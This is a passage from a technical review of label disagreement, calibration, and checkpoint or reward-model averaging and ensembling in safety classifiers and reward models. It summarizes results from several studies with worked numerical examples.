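The researchers compared models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three severity levels, using the majority label as the correct answer. To measure how closely the predictions matched the votes, they used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual vote shares. Zero is a perfect match, but five votes are only a sample, so even a model that exactly predicted the vote shares of the whole pool of annotators would score about 0.069. The last column below gives each step's reduction in the Brier score as a share of the gap between 0.294 and 0.069.

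| Model | Uses vote shares | Brier score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | No | 0.294 | 0% |
| + temperature scaling, which rescales confidence by one number | No | 0.182 | 50% |
| + 12-number adjustment fitted to majority labels | No | 0.164 | 58% |
| + 12-number adjustment fitted to vote shares | Yes | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retrained on vote shares, then adjusted | Yes | 0.137 | 70% |

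Retraining on the votes improved the adjusted model's Brier score by only 0.007. Without adjustment, the retrained model scored 0.155, worse than the original model with adjustment. The adjustment doesn't require several votes per comment, because its 12 numbers describe the dataset as a whole. Fitting it to one vote per comment gave the same score as fitting it to all five. Before any adjustment, training on votes cut the Brier score by about half but raised macro-F1 only from 0.685 to 0.696.

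The result only partly carried over to other data. Temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap on a dataset of ironic remarks but only 27% on ConvAbuse, a collection of abusive messages to chatbots. Combining it with retraining closed only 32% on ConvAbuse. The paper's claim that temperature scaling recovers most of the gap on all three datasets is therefore wrong for ConvAbuse, although temperature scaling did produce most of the improvement there.

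Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found that retraining on annotators' votes helped much more than temperature scaling. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labeled each item. Temperature scaling reduced the KL divergence between the votes and the model's predictions only from 0.226 to 0.212, while training on the votes reduced it to 0.136. Kohli's original model was hardly overconfident, so temperature scaling had little to correct.

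The choice of checkpoint may partly explain the difference. Kohli trained for five epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, while Bisharat and colleagues trained every model for a fixed eight epochs. If their models became overconfident late in training, an earlier checkpoint might have given them some of the benefit they got from calibration. A team can test this with little extra work by comparing its checkpoints before and after rescaling.

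Kohli's results also show that the ranking of models can depend on the target they are scored against. The model trained on majority labels had the lower calibration error against the majority label (0.036 compared with 0.098), but the model trained on votes matched the vote distribution much better. About 10 annotators per item gave most of the improvement in matching the votes, while learning which items were more contested took 20 to 50. This may be one reason Bisharat and colleagues' models, with five votes per comment, could barely identify contested comments (AUC 0.54).

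A model that matches the overall vote can still predict one group's votes less accurately than another's. In the irony dataset, men and women called almost the same share of remarks ironic, but their majorities disagreed on 26% of items. Compared with the adjusted majority-label model, training on vote shares improved the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.205 on men's votes and from 0.249 to 0.244 on women's, so the gap between the groups stayed about the same. A single probability per remark can't match both groups' votes when they differ, so choosing another checkpoint could only shift the errors between them.

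### Bielik Guard's two thresholds

A model trained to predict vote shares can still be evaluated with inconsistent thresholds. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes safety classifiers for Polish, released in February. More than 1,500 volunteers gave over 60,000 ratings of 6,885 texts, an average of seven to eight ratings per text. The developers trained the classifiers to predict the share of volunteers who placed a text in each of five categories, such as hate or self-harm. To compute F1, they counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of its raters had put it there, but counted the model as flagging it if the predicted share was above 0.5.

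A perfect prediction can therefore count as a mistake. If four of seven raters consider a text hateful, the share is 57%, which is below the cutoff. A classifier that predicts 0.57 produces a false positive, while one that predicts 0.49 is scored as correct. Bielik Guard's developers trained for a fixed three epochs, but a team that selected checkpoints by this F1 would tend to favor checkpoints that underestimate the share of votes on borderline texts.

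The reported results fit this pattern. The larger model's overall F1 of 0.791 and recall of 83.5% imply a precision of about 75%, so it flags more texts than the test labels mark as harmful. Its F1 was lowest for hate, at 0.667, compared with 0.879 for self-harm and 0.915 for sexual content. Wróbel and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of hate speech, but the mismatched thresholds may contribute, because subjective categories probably have more texts with 50% to 60% of the votes. Using 0.6 for both thresholds would remove the mismatch without retraining.

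### Predicting individual annotators

Some researchers model each annotator separately instead of predicting how the votes split overall. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition that tested both approaches on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and inference. Of the fifteen teams that submitted predictions, the three that best predicted vote distributions all built them from predictions of individual annotators' labels.

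Predicting individual annotators' labels was much harder with a large pool of annotators. On the irony data, with 506 annotators, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common label. On the inference data, with four annotators, the corresponding figures were 12.4% and 34.5%. But the leading systems on the inference data also used the annotators' written explanations of their labels, which a moderation service wouldn't have for a new prompt. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether the systems could predict a new annotator's labels.

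The organizers stopped using cross-entropy, citing work that found it counterintuitive as a measure of distance between distributions. For unordered labels they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. It is easy to interpret but needs several votes per item. When predictions are compared with the full 60% share for the story, the checkpoint that predicts 0.60 has the smaller distance. When they are compared with one random vote, the expected distance is 0.96 for that checkpoint and 0.82 for the one that predicts 0.95, so the ranking reverses. Log loss is safer for a validation set with one vote per item.

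### Asking the same person again

One vote per story is enough to rank checkpoints by log loss, but it can't show why the votes are split. If 60% of the votes on a set of similar stories are "unsafe", people may all agree about which stories are unsafe, with 60% of the stories falling in that group. Asking several people about each story can rule this out, but not the explanations in the next table, in which each person votes independently.

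| Cause of the split | Expected "unsafe" votes from ten people | Chance that one person gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone considers the story unsafe but slips 40% of the time | 6 | 52% |
| Everyone is torn and leans slightly toward "unsafe" | 6 | 52% |
| Six in ten people firmly say "unsafe" and the rest firmly say "safe" | 6 | 100% |

Asking annotators to judge the same item again separates firm differences of opinion from slips and indecision. Gordon and colleagues used a public dataset of online comments in which some annotators had judged the same comment more than once. When 55% to 60% of annotators called a comment toxic, people contradicted their earlier answer 29% of the time. That rate would be zero if everyone held a firm opinion and about 48% if each person's repeat answers were independent, so these splits seem to involve both stable differences and inconsistency.

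The formula that turns agreement between two annotators into an error rate also works for one annotator asked twice. A 29% rate of self-contradiction implies that each vote has a 17.6% chance of differing from the person's usual answer. Correcting a 60% toxic vote for this gives (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 65%, so more than a third of annotators would usually call the comment non-toxic. The votes on a single comment are weak evidence of this disagreement, though. If everyone usually called it toxic but had a 17.6% chance of voting the other way, six or fewer of ten votes would still be "toxic" about 8% of the time.

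Gordon and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier against estimates of each annotator's usual answer. Its AUC was 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against these individual estimates. A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority label scored 0.734. Gordon and colleagues call such scores the highest any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy but not of recall. The real classifier's recall was 0.499, already above the hypothetical one's 0.494, and a classifier that flagged everything would have a recall of 1.

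The correction worked fairly well on 577 comments that some annotators had judged at least three times. It closed 27% of the gap between measured accuracy and accuracy against people's most frequent answers, so most of the distortion remained.

Asking the same question again can't show whether an annotator made a slip or is really undecided. VariErr, the inference dataset in the 2025 competition, had four annotators explain their labels and then judge whether each label and explanation was valid. This helps identify labels that nobody can defend. But many participants in Wu's choice-blindness study defended choices they hadn't made, so annotators should judge the item again without seeing the recorded label before they judge it with an explanation. If the votes converge after the team clarifies its policy, the unclear policy probably caused the disagreement.

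A team needs repeated labels for only part of its validation set. Five people could each judge the same 200 randomly chosen items twice, some weeks apart, giving 2,000 votes. That would show how often annotators contradict themselves, to within about three percentage points. The team should record who cast each vote, and add a separate group of items on which its leading checkpoints disagree.

If annotators mostly contradict themselves and a careful review settles the answer, the team can rank checkpoints against the reviewed labels. If annotators are consistent but disagree with one another, the team should compare checkpoints using vote shares and group scores. It should also decide whose judgment the classifier is supposed to follow before seeing which checkpoint scores best.

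## Averaging checkpoints or models

A team can average several checkpoints instead of keeping only one. Averaging reduces the influence of what the checkpoints don't share, including much of what they memorized from wrong labels. It also changes which checkpoints are worth saving, because a checkpoint that does badly alone can improve an average.

### Weight averages, ensembles and temperatures

Let θ be the list of a model's weights and f(x; θ) its raw output for item x, before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability. Weight averaging takes K checkpoints from one run, averages each weight across them, and uses the result as a single model:

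θ̄ = (θ₁ + … + θ_K) / K, with output f(x; θ̄).

Training software can update this average during training, so only one extra copy of the weights has to be stored. Scoring a response takes the same compute as it would without averaging.

An ensemble averages the outputs of several models, which usually come from separate runs:

output = [f(x; θ₁)/τ₁ + … + f(x; θ_K)/τ_K] / K.

An ensemble of K separately trained models takes K training runs, and every response has to pass through all K models. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* describes a version that needs only one training run, in which checkpoints from that run vote, but each response still has to pass through every checkpoint. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten small output layers on one shared, frozen language model, which took up 9.34 gigabytes instead of the roughly 90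 that ten separate reward models with about 2 billion weights each would have filled. However, models that share so much are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

Each τ is a temperature. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw output by the τ that gives the lowest validation loss, which takes seconds to find. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but it can change a safety classifier's decision if the threshold isn't 0.5. For example, a raw output of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, but with a temperature of 2 the probability drops to 0.82, which no longer passes a threshold of 0.9.

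Weight averaging and ensembling can both change which response or label is chosen. The temperatures inside an ensemble can too, because they determine how much each member counts. If three reward models give a pair margins of 4, −1 and −1, the average is positive. If the first model is overconfident, dividing its margin by a temperature of 4 reduces it to 1, and the average becomes negative.

### Averages that keep improving

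Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (*Post-Hoc Reversal*, 2024) tested all three methods on CIFAR-10-N, which pairs the CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from ordinary annotators. They compared several label sets for the same images, using the original labels as the clean set. In a set with one annotator's label per image, about 17% of the labels are wrong. The "Worst" set uses a wrong label whenever at least one of three annotators gave one, so about 40% of its labels are wrong. They trained eight networks on each set for 100 epochs.

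Single networks overfitted more as the noise increased, and some of their error curves showed double descent. On the Worst set, a single network's test error rose between epochs 5 and 50, while the error of the weight average from the same run fell. Single networks performed best at about epoch 5, and ensembles of eight weight-averaged networks at about epoch 60. Ranjan and colleagues call this post-hoc reversal, because the ranking of the epochs reverses once the models are averaged.

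Their remedy, post-hoc selection, ranks epochs by the score of the averaged model:

1. After each epoch, add the new weights to the running average.
2. Fit a temperature to the averaged model on the validation set.
3. Record the averaged model's validation error or loss.
4. At the end, keep the average from the epoch with the best value.

With several runs, they stop all of them at the same epoch to avoid searching every combination of epochs. The usual practice is to find each run's best single epoch and then average. The table gives the test error of the ensemble of eight averaged networks under each approach, with the chosen epoch in parentheses.

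| Label set | Wrong labels | Single network | Ensemble, epoch chosen before averaging | Ensemble, epoch chosen after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 9.75% (92) | 8.30% (92) | **8.24%** (96) |
| One annotator | 17% | 28.63% (22) | 24.80% (22) | **23.50%** (67) |
| Worst | 40% | 46.84% (10) | 44.30% (10) | **42.88%** (24) |

On the Worst set, the single networks were on average 2.8 points worse at epoch 24 than at epoch 10, but the ensemble built from the longer runs was 1.4 points better. Epochs 10 and 24 were chosen using validation data, while the test curves looked best at epochs 5 and 60, so the size of the shift in the best epoch is uncertain. A team without the computing budget for eight runs would still have gained something by averaging weights within a single run and choosing the epoch afterward, which gave an error of 44.14%.

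Ranjan and colleagues measured these errors against noisy test labels to imitate a team that has no clean ones, so the gains are hard to interpret. The networks had probably learned some of the annotators' common confusions and were scored as correct when they repeated them. If the 40% noise were symmetric, an error of 42.88% would correspond to a true error of about 5%. But the same ensemble had an error of 8.24% when its training and test labels were both clean, and it is very unlikely to have learned more from worse labels.

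Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, provide the missing test on clean labels. An exponential moving average gives recent weights more influence than old ones:

average ← α × average + (1 − α) × current weights.

With α = 0.998 and an update every 16 steps, the average mostly reflects the last several thousand steps. After training on human labels that were about 40% wrong, the averaged network classified 86.7% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, versus 77.7% with standard training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 65.2% and 55.5%. Averaging therefore improves target accuracy, at least for image networks trained long enough to memorize their labels.

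The moving average still needed early stopping. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy peaked at epoch 100 and then fell to 55.5% by the end of training, as the network memorized the wrong labels and earlier weights faded from the average. The researchers found that the falling learning rate, not the extra epochs, caused this memorization. When the learning rate is close to zero, successive checkpoints are also nearly identical, so averaging them changes little. On satellite images, Ranjan and colleagues found that a constant learning rate gave the worst single networks and the best averaged ones. A team that plans to average should probably try a schedule that keeps the learning rate higher.

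The gains were smaller on tasks closer to reward modeling. On five binary classification tasks based on census data, Ranjan and colleagues found that choosing the epoch after averaging (post-hoc selection) changed the ensemble's error by at most 0.23 points, and increased it in two cases. When they trained BERT to predict star ratings from Yelp reviews, weight averaging with post-hoc selection cut the error from 39.4% to 37.3%, but 1.4 of those 2.1 points came from averaging alone. They acknowledge that post-hoc selection makes little difference when there is little noise or when there is so much data that the model rarely trains on an item twice. The second condition holds for many reward models.

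The method can still matter in short runs on small datasets. The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on 8,850 example conversations for six epochs. The best single checkpoint mispredicted 32.8% of words and word parts, compared with 30.8% for ordinary averaging and 29.7% for post-hoc selection. Saving a checkpoint every 0.7 epochs worked best on a test of general knowledge. Saving less often left too few checkpoints to average, and saving more often added too many weak ones from early in the run.

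### Unstable errors and shared errors

Ranjan and colleagues suggest that averaging works because a network's fit to wrong labels is unstable. On the Worst set, the predicted class of a mislabeled training image changed between epochs about twice as often as that of a correctly labeled one. (Label Wave uses the same instability to decide when to stop training.) What the network learns to fit a wrong label at one epoch is partly lost by the next, so it gets little weight in the average, while patterns shared by all the checkpoints keep their full weight. In the epochs where the reversal occurred, averaging lowered the error on correctly labeled training images and raised it on mislabeled ones, as this explanation predicts.

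The same reasoning suggests that averaging will not remove an error that every checkpoint shares, and may make the resulting mistakes more consistent. Suppose a reward model's margin on some pair would be 0.5 in favor of the better response, but memorized labels shift it at each checkpoint by a normally distributed random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A single checkpoint then ranks the pair correctly 69% of the time. If the shifts are independent, the average of nine checkpoints' margins ranks it correctly 93% of the time. Now suppose all nine checkpoints have also learned to favor longer responses, which lowers the margin by 1. A single checkpoint is then right 31% of the time, and the average only 7%. Checkpoints from one run aren't independent, so both effects would be weaker in practice.

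This is an inference from the mechanism, because Ranjan and colleagues didn't test systematic errors. A possible exception is an error that the model learns late, because an average that includes early checkpoints will show less of it. But if the validation labels contain the same error, post-hoc selection will favor a later epoch, when the average also shows the error.

### Weight-averaged reward models

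In *WARM* (weight-averaged reward models), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the final weights of several reward model training runs, rather than checkpoints from a single run. The runs started from the same pretrained language model but differed in data order, learning rate and other settings. The shared start is essential because two networks trained from scratch can store the same knowledge in different places, and averaging their weights would scramble it. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), the internal units of such networks need to be matched up before averaging.

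Ramé and colleagues studied label noise using pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, labeled by a large language model instead of people. They swapped 25% of the training labels and trained two reward models. Both matched about 90% of the correct training labels and 45% to 49% of the swapped ones. Their validation accuracy was about 77%, so without memorization they should have matched only about 23% of the swapped labels. This is unusually direct evidence that reward models can memorize wrong preferences.

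The weight average matched fewer of the swapped labels than an ensemble of the same two models did. It was also slightly more accurate on summaries from new sources, where all the accuracies were within about a point of one another. In a separate test without swapped labels, the researchers averaged the checkpoints from steps 8,000 and 10,000 of a single run. They report larger gains when the two models were more different, but still of less than one point.

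Ramé and colleagues explain weight averaging's advantage over ensembles with a simplified model of a network that first detects features and then uses them. If a run learns a feature with probability p, the feature's weight in a large ensemble is proportional to p. In a weight average it is proportional to p², because averaging dilutes both the detector and its use. A feature that 90% of runs learn outweighs one that 10% learn by 81 to 1 in a weight average, compared with 9 to 1 in an ensemble. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods. Ramé and colleagues therefore write that if each reward model relies mainly on length, WARM will probably do so too.

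In WARM's best-known result, a policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. That experiment had no swapped labels, so it shows resistance to over-optimization more than resistance to label noise. The language model that judged the comparisons had also labeled the training data, so it wouldn't have penalized a bias it had passed on to the reward models. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the eventual decline in quality but didn't raise the peak.

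### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles with noisy labels. Following Gao and colleagues, they had a gold reward model, here with 7 billion weights, label pairs of responses, and then flipped either none or 25% of the labels. They trained five small reward models on the same data for five epochs with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways:

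- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance among the five

Using the lowest score or subtracting a variance penalty is meant to stop a policy from exploiting one faulty member. Suppose one model scores a bad response at 3 and the other four score it at 0, while all five score a better response at 0.5. The bad response has the higher mean, 0.6 to 0.5. The better response has the higher minimum, 0.5 to 0. It also scores higher under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, which reduces the bad response's score to −0.12 and leaves the better one at 0.5.

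In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles raised the true score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. With flipped labels, averaging the members' scores still led to over-optimization, but the two cautious methods did not. Four or five members gave most of the benefit. An ensemble can retain some memorized labels and still choose better responses, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Ramé and colleagues' claim that ensembles don't make reward models more robust to noisy labels. Ramé and colleagues combined two models and measured which labels they had memorized, while Coste and colleagues combined five and measured the quality of the responses they selected.

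Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their result concerns scattered errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for errors that all members of an ensemble share. They pretrained five versions of a language model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On the Reddit summaries, those chosen by best-of-N selection with a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of models that differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of models with different pretraining reached 90%. Checkpoints from a single run share their pretraining and their fine-tuning seed, so they are likely to be less diverse than the members of either ensemble.

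Even the more diverse ensembles failed when their members shared an error. Training policies against helpfulness reward models raised the share of responses containing a list to about 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble. In summarization, the policy trained against the ensemble doubled the length of its summaries. This suggests that averaging doesn't remove shared errors, although not all of these errors came from the labels. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data, so annotators hadn't favored them. The reward models made the same error when scoring responses unlike those in their training data. In the summarization data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer, and training the policy greatly exaggerated that preference.

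Taking the lowest score can also fail when one model's scores are consistently higher than another's. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to both scores, so one reward model may score every response to a prompt ten points higher than another. The lowest score then always comes from the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty that keeps each pair's scores centered on zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because adding a constant to every response's score doesn't change the ranking.

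### Results from 2025 and 2026

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general version of this pattern in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. A policy optimized against a growing ensemble approaches the quality it would have reached with the true reward, provided the members' errors average out to zero. Adding members does not remove the harm from an error they share.

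Newer experiments also find that the benefit of an ensemble depends on how much its members differ. *BaseReward* (2025) combined trained reward models that judge responses about images and text. Adding a different kind of model, trained only on text, raised the ensemble's average accuracy on text benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7%. In *OSReward* (2026), language models judged whether software agents had completed tasks on a computer. A majority vote of the best three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, at several times the cost, because the judges tended to fail on the same cases. At least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases, but voting could not reliably identify the correct verdict.

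Combining models can also make the result worse. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) took a majority vote over four ways of prompting a small language model to judge responses. Averaged over 13 models, the vote scored 20.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 34.5% for the best single method, because three weak methods outvoted the better one. These judges and those in *OSReward* were prompted rather than trained on human labels, so the results provide little evidence about memorization, but they show that an equal vote is a poor choice when the members differ a lot in quality. The same caution applies to including very early checkpoints in an average.

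Two other studies support weight averaging as a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merged models that predict the reward of an unfinished response, and the merged model guided text generation almost as well as the ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) trains a reward model with several parallel components, called experts, then averages their weights to get a model with an ordinary structure. The averaged model resisted over-optimization better than a conventionally trained reward model. For safety classifiers, *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) merges several fine-tuned models into one called UniGuard, but this is a different task from averaging checkpoints trained on the same noisy labels.

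None of these newer studies averages checkpoints from a single reward-model run on noisy human preferences and scores the result on trusted labels. A team can run that test by adding the average to its candidates. If the average is half a percentage point more accurate than the final checkpoint and disagrees with it on 5% of comparisons, the team could identify the better one 97.5% of the time with trusted labels on about 380 disputed comparisons, drawn from a set of 7,700 comparisons.
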